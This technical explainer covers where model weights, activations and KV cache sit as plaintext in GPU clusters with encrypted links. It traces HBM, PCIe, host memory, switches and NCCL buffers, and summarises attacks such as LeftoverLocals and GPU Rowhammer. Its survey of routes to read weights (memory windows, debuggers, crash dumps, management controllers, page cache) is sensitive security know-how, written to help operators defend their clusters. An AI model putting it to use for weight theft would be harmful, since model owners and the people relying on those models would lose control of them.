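# Where model weights and activations stay unencrypted in GPU clusters with encrypted links

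## What does link encryption protect, and where does it stop?

A GPU cluster is a group of servers whose graphics processors (GPUs) divide one AI model among them and exchange data over fast links. Operators can encrypt those links so that someone who taps a cable collects only scrambled bits. Link encryption protects data only between two directly connected devices. The receiving device decrypts the data into readable form, called plaintext. A plaintext exposure point is any place where hardware holds or handles plaintext, so that whoever controls the place can read it. Cables are a small part of the route that a model's data takes through a cluster, and most exposure points are elsewhere.

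### The parts of a cluster

A GPU keeps the data it is working on in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the GPU chip. Several GPUs share a server with one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system and have their own memory, called host memory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a security study of NVIDIA's GPUs, uses a test machine with a common layout: two AMD CPUs and eight H100 GPUs with 80 GB of HBM each. PCIe, a general-purpose connection inside the server, joins the CPUs to the GPUs and network cards. The network cards can be small computers themselves. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* describes the "SmartNICs" in AI servers as chips with their own cluster of CPUs and dedicated hardware for network protocols and encryption.

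NVIDIA's GPUs also connect directly to one another over links called NVLink, which are joined by switch chips called NVSwitch. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs this way, with 130 TB/s of total bandwidth, according to *Making Protocol Effects Explicit* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Data going farther passes through a network card and then through network switches, which forward packets by address.

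Engineers sort these connections into three networks, which *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) defines by purpose. The local network (NVLink, for example) spans a server or a rack, up to about 10 metres. The backend network connects the GPUs of different servers, typically over links of 10 to 150 metres at 400 gigabits per second or more. The frontend network is the ordinary data-centre network. Some operators run the backend and frontend on the same physical equipment.

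### What travels, and when

The data most worth stealing are weights, activations, gradients and the KV cache. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training and reuses on every input, so anyone who copies them has the model. Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes, layer by layer, from a particular input. Gradients exist only in training and give the direction and size of each weight's next correction. The KV cache stores what a language model has computed about the text so far, so that it need not process the whole text again for each new word.

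Weights and activations differ a lot in size. *The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives formulas for both. Weights take P × s bytes, where P is the number of weights and s is the number of bytes per number, and gradients follow the same formula. The activations that one layer passes on take B × T × d × s bytes, for B sequences of T tokens (word fragments) with d numbers representing each token. At two bytes per number, 70 billion weights take 140 GB, more than one H100 holds. One sequence of 8,192 tokens in a model with d = 8,192 produces about 134 MB of activations per layer.

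When a job starts, each server fetches its share of the weights from storage and copies it into HBM, usually through host memory. In a model that is serving users, the weights mostly stay there. Several training methods, however, save memory by splitting the weights across many GPUs, and each GPU gathers the missing pieces of a layer just before computing that layer. This parameter gathering sends weights across the links repeatedly throughout training.

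In training, GPUs also send each other gradients. When GPUs hold the same weights and work on different examples, they have to add up their gradients before updating the weights. They do this with an all-reduce, which sums one array from each GPU and gives every GPU the result.

A model in service generates its own traffic, and Zhu and colleagues sort it by how the operator has split the model:

- GPUs that share the work of a single layer combine their partial results, often with an all-reduce.
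- GPUs that hold successive groups of layers pass activations down the line.
- In a mixture-of-experts model, where each token uses only some parts of the network, GPUs send tokens to whichever GPU holds the right part.
- If one set of GPUs reads the prompt and another writes the answer, the KV cache moves from the first set to the second.

This goes on constantly. For one model, GLM-5.2, Zhu and colleagues put communication at 32.4% of the time spent on generating text.

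According to *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025), when a layer is split across GPUs, the exchanges within it stay inside the high-bandwidth groups of GPUs, while the largest jobs extend across data-centre buildings. An eavesdropper on the backend network would therefore probably miss much of the traffic within layers, but would see gradients, activations passed between groups of layers, and any weights the training method gathers from distant servers.

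### What encryption does, and why computing undoes it

Most schemes that protect this traffic use the AES-GCM cipher. Dworkin's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (2007), published by the US standards institute NIST, is the standard for it. Sender and receiver share a secret key. For each message, the sender picks a starting value it has never used with that key, counts up from it, and encrypts each count with AES, which yields 128 unpredictable bits at a time. It then flips each data bit whose matching unpredictable bit is 1, an operation called exclusive-or. The receiver generates the same unpredictable bits and flips the same data bits back.

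The sender also computes a short tag over the encrypted data and any headers that must stay readable, such as addresses. To detect tampering, the receiver recomputes the tag and rejects the message if the two differ. Dworkin warns that repeating a starting value can destroy the protection almost entirely, so designers of cluster encryption put a lot of care into counters. In June 2026, NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) confirmed that the ongoing revision of the standard will remove tags shorter than 96 bits.

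A processor can't do useful arithmetic on data encrypted with AES-GCM. Suppose AES-GCM encrypts 3 by XORing it with the unpredictable bits 11001011, which gives 200, and encrypts 5 with the bits 00010100, which gives 17. Adding 200 and 17 gives 217, which decrypts to 18 with the first set of bits and 205 with the second, not 8. Homomorphic ciphers allow sums on encrypted numbers, but they are much slower, and AES-GCM isn't one of them. So a GPU that multiplies activations by weights needs both in plaintext, and a switch that adds up gradients needs the gradients in plaintext. Gu and colleagues conclude that code and data have to be in plaintext in the GPU's own memory at runtime.

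### Who holds the keys

Encryption schemes for networks differ mainly in which devices hold the key, because those devices can decrypt.

MACsec, the IEEE 802.1AE standard for Ethernet, is the usual form of link encryption. IEEE 802.1's *802.1AE-2006* page describes how two neighbouring devices authenticate each other and elect one of them as key server to distribute the keys. Each key serves a single hop, so the switch at the end of the hop decrypts the frame, checks the tag and, if the packet has farther to go, encrypts it again with the next hop's key.

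Seaman's *MACsec hops*, a 2012 note for the IEEE group responsible for the standard, explains why MACsec was deliberately limited to one hop. This design needs few keys, which keeps the hardware fast and affordable, and the network can change its paths without agreeing on new keys. Switches also learn from each frame's source address where to send later traffic, so a switch that could not check frames could be misled by forged ones. The aim was to protect the network's own operation as much as its users' data. According to the standard itself, in a passage Seaman quotes, MACsec "cannot protect against attacks facilitated by the trusted components themselves". In an AI cluster, therefore, the owner of the data has to trust every switch on the path. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI*, which ends by advertising Rambus's encryption products, makes the same point.

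With end-to-end encryption, only the two endpoints hold the key, so the switches between them forward data they cannot decrypt. IPsec does this for internet packets, but only between the endpoints the operator chooses. If those are gateways at the edges of two sites, traffic behind each gateway is in plaintext.

Servers in GPU clusters mostly use remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which a network card reads or writes another server's memory without involving that server's CPU or operating system. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that RDMA bypasses the software that runs TLS, the usual encryption for internet connections. The network card therefore has to do the encrypting.

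In PSP, a protocol from Google, the receiving card holds a device key that nobody should be able to read out of the hardware, and derives a separate key from it for each connection. The sender also needs the connection key, and the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol* page recommends that the sending software supply it to the card with each packet. Software on the sending server therefore has access to the key. Linux so far supports PSP only for TCP, the protocol used for ordinary connections, and has no software fallback for servers whose cards don't support it.

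Ultra Ethernet, an industry standard for AI networks whose first version appeared in June 2025, has an optional security layer that manages keys differently. An operator defines a "secure domain", a group of network endpoints, and a management service gives every member the same domain key. Members use it directly or derive further keys from it. The switches hold no key, and Hoefler and colleagues call them untrusted. The shared key scales well to large jobs, but an intruder who extracts it from one member could probably decrypt the whole domain's traffic.

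The end-to-end encryption in both PSP and Ultra Ethernet runs between network cards, so it does not protect data moving between a card and a GPU. Hoefler and colleagues state that their security layer leaves the card's interactions with host memory to other mechanisms.

### One tensor from server to server

Suppose a GPU in server A sends a tensor (an array of numbers, perhaps gradients) to a GPU in server B. Every Ethernet link on the way uses MACsec, and the cluster uses no other encryption. Semiconductor Engineering reports that AI networks mainly use MACsec on the long links between data centres, so many operators encrypt less than this. Two nearby servers might have three switches between them, in which case the tensor passes through the following points.

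| Stop | State of the data | Who controls the stop |
|---|---|---|
| HBM of the GPU in server A | Plaintext | Operator of server A |
| PCIe in server A | Plaintext | Operator of server A, or a person with access to the hardware |
| Host memory of server A (the tensor may skip it) | Plaintext | Operator of server A |
| Network card of server A | Plaintext until it leaves the port | Operator of server A, and the supplier of the card's firmware |
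| Cable to the first switch | Encrypted, key 1 | Anyone who can reach the cable |
| First switch | Plaintext | Network operator |
| Cable to the middle switch | Encrypted, key 2 | Anyone who can reach the cable |
| Middle switch | Plaintext | Network operator |
| Cable to the last switch | Encrypted, key 3 | Anyone who can reach the cable |
| Last switch | Plaintext | Network operator |
| Cable to server B | Encrypted, key 4 | Anyone who can reach the cable |
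| Network card of server B | Plaintext after it enters the port | Operator of server B, and the supplier of the card's firmware |
| Host memory of server B (the tensor may skip it) | Plaintext | Operator of server B |
| PCIe in server B | Plaintext | Operator of server B, or a person with access to the hardware |
| HBM of the GPU in server B | Plaintext | Operator of server B |

MACsec protects the tensor at four of the fifteen stops on its path. With GPUDirect RDMA, NVIDIA's method for letting the network card read and write GPU memory directly, the tensor skips host memory and the total falls to thirteen. MACsec is an Ethernet standard and doesn't apply to NVLink and NVSwitch traffic, which takes a different path. End-to-end encryption between the network cards would keep the tensor encrypted inside the three switches, but the other plaintext stops, all inside the two servers, would remain.

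Some switches handle more of the data than others. In an example network from Hoefler and colleagues, two servers in one group have four equally short paths between them, and Ultra Ethernet can spread the packets of one transfer over all four. Each middle switch would then forward roughly a quarter of the tensor, while the first and last switches would still forward all of it.

A cloud tenant has most reason to worry about the right-hand column, because the cloud company operates both the servers and the network. Confidential computing aims to remove the operator from the trust boundary, the set of components that a customer has to trust. Its basic unit is the confidential virtual machine. The host's software can read an ordinary virtual machine's memory. For a confidential one, the CPU creates a temporary key, encrypts everything the virtual machine writes to host memory, and decrypts it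 only on the CPU chip. Intel and AMD both sell CPUs that do this, and NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing extends the protected area to the GPU.

The customer still needs evidence that the machine at the other end works this way. The hardware provides it through attestation, a signed report of its identity and the software it runs. For NVIDIA's GPUs, Gu and colleagues trace the signature to an identity key that the manufacturer burns into each chip. A customer can check the report before sending the machine the key that decrypts the weights.

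## Are model weights readable in GPU memory?

Model weights are readable in the memory of most GPUs that serve large models. The H100 keeps weights in its HBM as plaintext even in confidential-computing (CC) mode, and NVIDIA has not clearly stated in public that its newer data-centre chips encrypt their HBM. CC mode restricts who can access that plaintext. When the mode is off, a server administrator can read it with ordinary tools.

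### Why the weights stay in HBM

To produce one token, a GPU running a conventional language model computes every layer in turn, so it reads all of the model's weights from HBM. NVIDIA lists a peak HBM bandwidth of 8 TB/s for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. At that rate, a GPU reads the 140 GB of a 70-billion-weight model in 17.5 milliseconds. Blackwell's PCIe link to the host carries at most 128 GB/s in each direction, so fetching the weights from host memory would take 1.1 seconds for each pass through the model. Operators would avoid serving a model that way if they could. On Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, HBM reaches up to 22 TB/s and the PCIe link is no faster, so the gap is nearly three times as wide.

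Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their weights for each token, but the next token may need different ones, so operators generally keep the whole model loaded. The weights therefore stay in HBM from the moment the model loads until the operator shuts it down, which may be weeks later. Someone who can read HBM can return to it at any time during that period, whereas an eavesdropper on a storage link has to be listening when the weights are transferred.

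The biggest models don't fit in one GPU's memory. Qwen 3.5, which NVIDIA uses for a benchmark discussed below, has 397 billion weights, or roughly 397 GB at one byte each. A B300, a late Blackwell chip, holds 288 GB, so a thief would need to read the HBM of at least two GPUs. They would normally be in the same server, under the same administrator.

### What encrypting HBM would take

The GPU's compute units need plaintext, but HBM doesn't have to hold it. Encryption engines in the GPU's memory controllers, the circuits on the chip that read and write HBM, could encrypt its memory much as CPUs encrypt the memory of confidential virtual machines. Data would then be plaintext in the chip's caches and registers but encrypted in HBM.

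GPU memory is hard to encrypt because it is so fast. AES handles 16 bytes at a time, so encrypting a Blackwell GPU's 8 TB/s of memory traffic means processing 500 billion blocks a second. A hardware engine that finishes one block per clock cycle at 2 GHz handles 2 billion a second, so a Blackwell GPU would need about 250 such engines running constantly, and a Rubin GPU nearly 700. The engines would take up chip area and power that designers could use for arithmetic. They would also delay every read slightly, although GPUs tolerate delay well because they have other work to switch to.

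Tamper detection would take more memory and bandwidth. AES-GCM, the cipher mode used on most links, needs a fresh starting value for each write and produces a tag, and the memory system would have to store both. A 16-byte tag on every 64 bytes of data adds a quarter to the space and the traffic. CPU makers have mostly avoided this by using AES-XTS, a mode that mixes the memory address into the encryption and stores nothing extra. However, AES-XTS always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same bits, and the cipher alone doesn't detect changes.

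NVIDIA could encrypt HBM traffic. One of its Blackwell cards, covered below, already encrypts its memory traffic at about 1.6 TB/s, a fifth of the rate HBM would need.

Encrypting HBM in the memory controller would protect against someone who probes the wires or accesses the memory chips directly. Software that can make the GPU read its own memory would still get plaintext, because the controller decrypts whatever the GPU requests. Keeping that software out requires separate access controls.

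### Which GPUs encrypt their memory

The H100 does not encrypt its HBM. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) report this in *Confidential LLM Inference*, which measures the overhead of running Llama 2 models in protected environments on CPUs and GPUs. NVIDIA's engineers have also confirmed it, arguing that memory inside the package is safe from common physical attack tools.

The claim that Blackwell fixed this also comes from the same paper. Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, a Blackwell chip, introduces encryption of both HBM and NVLink. They give no citation for this, and they did not test it because no cloud provider then offered a B100 in CC mode. According to NVIDIA, the NVLink claim is right, but the HBM claim is much harder to confirm.

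NVIDIA (2025) comes closest to an answer in the August release notes for its Trusted Computing Solutions software. It describes CC mode in nearly identical terms for the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition and the Blackwell B200, but it states only for the RTX PRO 6000 that transactions between the GPU and its external video memory are encrypted. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR memory, which comes as separate chips beside the GPU on the circuit board, while the B200 has HBM inside the package.

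NVIDIA updated its security white paper for Blackwell in the same month. The new version, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), describes the encrypted NVLink path and a faster encrypted path to the CPU, but does not mention encrypted HBM. It states that the keys used to encrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories" are kept where the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines, cannot reach them. This is not evidence that Blackwell's HBM is encrypted, because the sentence comes from *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), where it describes the H100, whose HBM is not encrypted.

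It is also unclear whether the B300 encrypts its HBM. In *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, NVIDIA says the B200 and B300 support NVLink encryption across up to eight GPUs but doesn't mention HBM. It also reports that CC mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% on a B300 system running Qwen 3.5, depending on prompt length and the number of simultaneous requests. NVIDIA attributes the loss to slower submission of work to the GPU and slower transfers from the CPU, not to memory encryption. This is weak evidence that HBM is unencrypted, since well-designed encryption engines might reduce throughput too little to show up.

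Chrapek and colleagues measured throughput losses of 4.4% to 7.5% on a rented H100 running a 7-billion-weight model, and attributed them mainly to PCIe transfers and the start of each GPU program. The H100's HBM is not encrypted, so these figures include no overhead from memory encryption. They expected the B100's protections to add noticeable overhead because they had found that memory encryption did so on CPUs.

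NVIDIA says Rubin's CC mode is designed to secure data at rest, in transit and in use. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes CC in general as a hardware-protected boundary around each tenant's virtual machine. Both descriptions could apply to either encrypted memory or plaintext memory behind a firewall.

AMD does not appear to have published a statement either way about the HBM of its Instinct accelerators.

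| GPU | Memory | Encrypted in CC mode? |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | HBM, in the package | No, according to Chrapek and colleagues and NVIDIA's engineers |
| B100 | HBM, in the package | Yes according to Chrapek and colleagues, untested and without a citation; no confirmation from NVIDIA |
| B200 | HBM, in the package | No statement from NVIDIA |
| B300 | HBM, in the package | No statement from NVIDIA |
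| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition | GDDR, on the circuit board | Yes, according to NVIDIA |
| Rubin | HBM, in the package | NVIDIA claims protection for data in use without specifying memory encryption |
| AMD Instinct | HBM, in the package | No known statement from AMD |

The most likely explanation for this pattern is that NVIDIA encrypts memory traffic when it crosses a circuit board and leaves it in plaintext when it stays inside the package. If NVIDIA had built HBM encryption, it would have good reason to advertise it, as it does with NVLink encryption, but its architecture page describes Blackwell's security only in terms of the PCIe and NVLink links. Chrapek and colleagues may still be right, and a customer whose plans depend on the answer should get it from NVIDIA in writing. Until then, it is safest to assume that any model served from HBM is stored there in plaintext.

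### How a host administrator reads GPU memory

The easiest way to read plaintext in HBM is through the host, without a probe. Nertney explains that in CC-off, the H100's standard mode, the encryption paths and the CC firewalls are inactive. Whoever runs the host then has several ways to access the memory.

One way to read weights from GPU memory is through the PCIe connection. A GPU appears to the CPU as ranges of addresses, some of which lead to its control registers while others are windows onto its memory. The driver uses these windows for routine work, and software with full privileges on the host can use them too. The GPU can't distinguish an administrator's reads from the driver's. An administrator who copies memory this way gets unlabeled bytes, but weights are large, regular arrays, so they shouldn't be hard to identify with some knowledge of the model's layout.

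The GPU driver and its tools provide another, more convenient way to read GPU memory. If the model runs directly on the host or in a container, the administrator controls the driver. NVIDIA's debugger can attach to a running GPU program and inspect its memory. NVIDIA's checkpoint tool can suspend a program and copy its GPU memory to host memory, so that the operator can resume it later. These are legitimate features, and a large operation would be hard to run without something like them, but they are designed for systems where the administrator is allowed to see the data.

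When a customer rents a whole virtual machine, the driver runs inside it, so the host can't use these tools as directly. This adds little protection with an ordinary virtual machine, because the host can read the weights as they pass through the machine's memory on the way to the GPU.

Crash dumps can expose model weights even if no attacker is present during the crash. When a GPU program fails, NVIDIA's software can write the program's state to a file for debugging, and the file can include the contents of GPU memory. Weights that existed only in HBM are then on a disk, perhaps on shared storage, where they may stay long after the job has ended and anyone with permission to read the directory can copy them. Operators who worry about weight theft should probably protect these files as carefully as the model itself.

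Servers also contain a baseboard management controller, a small processor with its own network connection that lets technicians control the machine remotely. According to Nertney, a technician who logs in to it can get full access to everything in the server, which he calls potentially catastrophic in the wrong hands. In CC mode, the H100 closes the management paths that could reach a tenant's data and leaves only anonymous information about the card's health available. It also disables JTAG, a hardware debugging interface. With CC mode off, preventing access through the controller depends on how well the operator secures the management network.

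CC mode blocks these routes with a protected memory region and a firewall on the GPU's registers. An administrator also can't expose the weights by turning CC mode off while they are in memory. According to Nertney, the H100 changes mode only through a reset, during which it locks its memory until firmware has scrubbed it. The lock also protects against cold-boot attacks, in which someone quickly restarts a machine and reads the data left in its memory.

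The host software sets CC mode, so a customer can't tell from inside the virtual machine whether it is on without checking the GPU's attestation report. When Chrapek and colleagues wrote, only Microsoft's Azure and Google Cloud offered H100s with CC mode in production. Regardless of the contract, anyone who served a model from H100s in another cloud was in effect exposing the weights to that cloud's administrators.

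### Leftover data

Other attacks come from users who share the GPU but have no control over the host. The best-known example is LeftoverLocals, which Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaif of the security company Trail of Bits disclosed in January 2024. Programs store intermediate results in local memory, a small, fast scratchpad on the GPU chip. On GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination, the hardware and driver did not clear this memory between programs, so one user's program could read what the previous program had left there.

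The attacker needed only permission to run GPU programs on the shared machine. On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a consumer card, the researchers recovered about 5.5 MB each time the victim launched a GPU program, or about 181 MB for one query to a language model with 7 billion weights. That was enough to reconstruct the model's answer with high accuracy. They captured the activations entering the final layer and, because the model was public, could use them to work out the words.

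LeftoverLocals read activations, not a complete set of weights, from the chip's scratchpad (local memory) rather than from HBM or GDDR. The researchers found no such leak on NVIDIA's GPUs. Apple fixed some of its newer chips, and Qualcomm issued a firmware patch for some devices. AMD announced a driver mode that clears local memory between programs, but an administrator has to turn it on, so a shared AMD machine may still have the flaw if its administrator never changed the setting.

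Encrypting memory would not have prevented any of this, because the attacker's program ran on the GPU and could read the data as plaintext. The fix was to clear the scratchpad.

Gu and colleagues list other attacks of this kind on NVIDIA GPUs, including leaks through shared caches, flaws in the partitioning of one GPU among several users, and injected code. They note that these attacks typically require sharing the GPU with the victim. In CC mode one confidential virtual machine has the whole GPU, so an attacker would first have to break into that machine.

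### Rowhammer on GPUs

Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM, the type of memory used in both HBM and GDDR. DRAM stores each bit as a tiny electric charge, in rows packed closely together. If a program accesses one row often enough in a short time, charge can leak from the neighbouring rows and flip some of their bits, which changes data the program has no permission to access. Researchers had known of the effect in CPU memory for about a decade before anyone showed it on a GPU.

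In *GPUHammer* (2025), Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar of the University of Toronto produced eight bit flips across four memory banks of an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory. A single flip can do a lot of damage if it hits the right bit. Weights in the 16-bit format have a 5-bit exponent, and flipping its top bit from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such flip in a widely used image classifier cut its accuracy from about 80% to 0.1%.

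*GPUHammer* corrupted data but revealed nothing about the victim's weights. The attack caused no bit flips on an A100, which uses HBM. NVIDIA recommended turning on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits and repairs single flips. On the card where the attack worked, ECC reduces speed by up to 10% and memory capacity by about 6%.

In 2026, researchers went from corrupting data to reading it. Two teams independently developed attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge, that flip bits in the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which memory each program may use. A flip in the right entry lets the attacker's program rewrite its own permissions and then read and write all of the GPU's memory. Both teams used NVIDIA cards with GDDR6, and both also reached the host's memory when the IOMMU, a hardware check on device access, was off. *GPUBreach*, by the Toronto group, also used flips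 in GDDR6 page tables, but took over the host with the IOMMU on by exploiting flaws in NVIDIA's driver.

| Study | Memory | What the attacker achieved |
|---|---|---|
| *LeftoverLocals* (2024) | On-chip scratchpad | Read another user's activations |
| *GPUHammer* (2025) | GDDR6 | Corrupted another user's weights |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | GDDR6 | Read and wrote GPU memory, then host memory |
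| *GPUBreach* (2026) | GDDR6 | Read and wrote GPU memory, then took over the host |

None of the Rowhammer attacks has succeeded on the HBM of a data-centre GPU, but researchers at ETH Zurich have flipped bits in HBM2 chips attached to a programmable test board, so HBM is not inherently immune. In practice, a combination of error correction, refresh of the memory rows, and limits on sharing probably protects an H100. Operators control only the sharing, and few let strangers share an H100 that is serving a valuable model.

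Encrypted memory would also help here, more than it does against most software attacks. With AES-XTS, flipping one bit of an encrypted 16-byte block scrambles the whole block on decryption, and the attacker can't choose the result. Forging a useful page-table entry would then depend mostly on luck, though corrupting a model would still be easy.

### How hard is it to probe HBM?

NVIDIA argues that HBM can stay in plaintext because tapping it is impractical. Both of its white papers include basic physical attacks in CC mode's threat model and exclude sophisticated ones. Basic attacks include the use of interposers, devices that sit between a chip and its connector and record the traffic, on PCIe or ordinary memory modules. The papers don't define sophisticated attacks, but Gu and colleagues, in their account of the threat model, describe them as removing the package's cover to probe the internal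 connections or the HBM. They consider such attacks technically difficult and highly likely to destroy the chip.

HBM is probably harder to tap than a plug-in memory module. An attacker can put a recorder between a memory module and its slot, but HBM has no slot. Its stacks sit millimetres from the GPU chip, connected by microscopic wires buried in the package. The H100 has 5,120 data wires to its HBM, each carrying about 5 billion bits a second. A probe on a single wire would collect one bit in every 5,120, which is useless for copying a model. The attacker would need to probe a large share of the wires at once, while the GPU kept running under load with its cooler off. If the model were spread over several GPUs, they would have to do this several times.

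The strongest reason for doubt is that "difficult" applies to an ordinary attacker using today's tools. Laboratories that analyse failed chips routinely open packages. A state that wanted a frontier model would have the equipment, and the cost of ruining many GPUs would be trivial compared with the value of the weights. Researchers have already read protected CPU memory with inexpensive probes on memory modules, which undermined similar assumptions about CPUs. The server's operator also owns the GPUs, so they can practise on as many as they like without anyone noticing the broken ones.

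An attacker with that sort of access would be unlikely to start with the HBM, because the weights first pass through host memory, PCIe and perhaps a network card, all of which are easier to reach than the inside of the package. Operators can reasonably leave HBM encryption for last, provided they have secured those other places. If CC mode is off, they are all exposed, and an attacker has little reason to probe the HBM.

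## What lies unencrypted between the GPU, the host's memory and the network card?

In a server without confidential computing, host memory holds weights and KV cache in plaintext, sometimes for as long as the server runs. Data sent to another server also crosses PCIe and reaches the network card in plaintext. This is true even with network encryption if the card does the encrypting, as it usually does for RDMA.

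### Who can read host memory

On Linux, a program can't normally read the memory of another user's program, but it can often inspect programs that run under its own account, which matters on servers where several services share an account. The administrator account, root, can read everything, and so can the hypervisor if the server is a virtual machine.

Network cards, disks and GPUs can also read and write host memory without involving the CPU. The IOMMU can limit this, but only if the administrator has turned it on.

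Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, also list other tenants of the same machine and people with physical access to it. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing, so they have a reason to make the list long. Another tenant would first have to break out of its own container or virtual machine. Physical access is a more realistic worry, because memory modules are much easier to probe than HBM.

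### Loading a model

Many open models come as safetensors files, which contain a readable header listing each tensor's name, shape and position, followed by the raw numbers. The usual loader maps the file into the program's memory, and the operating system reads each part from storage when the program first accesses it. According to NVIDIA, the loader then copies each tensor from host memory to the GPU.

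Linux keeps recently read file data in the page cache, an area of host memory, for reuse. The data stays there until the system needs the space, so a checkpoint could remain for days on a server with plenty of spare memory. Disk encryption doesn't protect this copy, because the operating system decrypts the data as it reads it. The copy matters most when a cloud provider's hypervisor can read the customer's memory but may have no key to the customer's encrypted disk. A program with permission to open the file gains no additional access from the page cache.

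Serving software often fills the page cache deliberately. By default, vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, maps the checkpoint and reads it as needed. If the file is on network storage (NFS) and fits within 90% of the available memory, vLLM reads it into the page cache ahead of time. With another setting, it reads each file fully into CPU memory before loading. For its own AI chips, AWS describes an option that puts the full checkpoint in shared memory, where every process of the job can access it. Shared memory can remain after the programs that use it exit, so the copy may stay there until someone deletes it or restarts the server.

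Loading can also take a long time. In NVIDIA's *Fast Model Loading*, a 554 GiB model spread over 16 GPUs took about 76 minutes to load from network storage before tuning and about 5 minutes after.

The data usually passes through pinned memory on its last step to the GPU. The operating system doesn't move this memory while a device is using it. If a tensor is in ordinary memory, the GPU driver copies it piece by piece through its own pinned buffer, where each piece lasts only until the next one overwrites it. By default, Linux doesn't clear the memory as soon as the program exits, only before giving it to another program, so root or the hypervisor might still find the last pieces there.

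Encrypting the checkpoint file leaves most of these copies in place. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) extends the safetensors format to encrypt each tensor with its own key, and each of those keys with a master key. Its loader decrypts a tensor on the CPU when a program first uses it, then keeps the plaintext in memory to avoid decrypting it again. Loading one tensor of about 300 MiB took 0.41 seconds and nearly 900 MiB of host memory at the peak, for three copies: the encrypted data, the decrypted data, and a second decrypted copy for Python. Decryption took only 0.055 seconds, and copying took most of the rest.

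The format lets the model's owner attach a policy that the machine must meet before a key server releases the master key. On a server without confidential computing, root could still read the decrypted tensors after the machine passes that check. The threat model covers only an attacker who has the file but not the key, which is a reasonable scope for a file format but doesn't include protecting a running model.

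GPUDirect Storage, NVIDIA's method for copying data from storage straight into GPU memory, bypasses host memory. *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors* (2025) describes a loader that can use it. This loader splits tensors into per-GPU pieces on the GPU, whereas programs using the standard safetensors library have to split them in host memory. On systems that don't meet the requirements for GPUDirect Storage, the loader can fall back to ordinary file reads, which go through host memory. An operator who wants to keep the weights out of host memory therefore has to check which path the loader is using. A checkpoint that the CPU must decrypt can't use the direct path.

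### Weights and KV cache that stay in host memory

Some software keeps weights in host memory on purpose. A vLLM (2025) post on its "sleep mode" describes two models that each fit on a GPU, but not together. Reloading one from storage takes 30 to 100 seconds or more. Level 1 sleep moves the idle model's weights to host memory, so vLLM can restore them quickly. Level 2 discards the weights, which then have to be loaded again. A model in level 1 sleep is an easier target than one in HBM, because a complete copy sits in host memory, possibly for hours.

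Some state remains in host memory even when the weights are gone. In an example from vLLM's *Sleep Mode* documentation, putting DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to sleep on four GPUs frees 80 GiB on each and backs up 2.35 GiB per GPU in host memory. That backup is too small to include most of the weights.

Operators also move the KV cache to host memory when the GPU runs short of space, so that the model doesn't have to reprocess a conversation when the user returns. Llama 3 70B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 80 layers, or about 328 KB per token at two bytes per number, so a conversation of 8,192 tokens takes about 2.7 GB. Someone who has the cache and the weights can probably recover the text, because each entry in the first layer depends only on one token and its position. The entries stay in host memory until the serving software evicts them to make room. If several servers share a pool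 of cached conversations, an administrator of any one of them may be able to read the entries.

An operator with too few GPUs can also save GPU memory when serving a mixture-of-experts model. Only some tokens use each expert, so the operator can leave most of the experts in host memory. The CPU then either runs them or sends them to the GPU when a token uses them. Most of the model's weights therefore stay in host memory for as long as the model is in service.

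### Buffers on the way to the network

When GPUs in different servers exchange data, NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL, usually handles the transfer. According to *HOCCL* (2026), the GPU copies a piece of the data into a staging buffer and notifies a helper program on the CPU, which then has the network card read the buffer and send the data.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying NCCL*, analysed version 2.19.1 of the library and found that the staging buffer is in host memory in these cases:

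- The network card doesn't support RDMA, so NCCL uses ordinary network connections.
- The card supports RDMA but can't access GPU memory directly.
- The message is small and NCCL uses its low-latency protocol, in which the CPU checks a flag after every four bytes of data. Checking flags in GPU memory over PCIe would be too slow, so the buffer has to be in host memory.

NCCL may also use host memory to move data between two GPUs in the same server. If the GPUs are attached to different CPUs, direct transfers over PCIe can be slow, so one GPU's process writes the data to shared memory and the other GPU's process reads it.

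Data passes through these buffers quickly. NCCL splits a transfer into parallel streams called channels and, for large messages, gives each channel a 4 MiB buffer with eight slots. A network card running at 400 gigabits per second can empty 4 MiB in 84 microseconds, so a program would have to copy data as fast as the card does to collect a whole set of gradients this way. Someone with root access has easier options, such as reading the GPU's memory directly.

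| Copy in host memory | How long it lasts | Who can read it, besides root and the hypervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint in the page cache | Until Linux needs the space; possibly days | Programs allowed to read the file |
| Tensors decrypted or cut up by the loader | Seconds to minutes, sometimes longer | Programs under the same account |
| Checkpoint in shared memory | Until someone deletes it or restarts the server | Programs with permission to open it |
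| Pinned buffers for loading | Until the next piece overwrites them | Programs under the same account, and the GPU |
| Weights of a sleeping model | Until the model wakes or the program ends | Programs under the same account |
| Offloaded KV cache | Until eviction, often minutes to hours | Programs under the same account, and other servers if they share the cache |
| Offloaded experts | As long as the model is in service | Programs under the same account |
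| NCCL's staging buffers | Microseconds to milliseconds in a busy job | Programs under the same account, and the network card |

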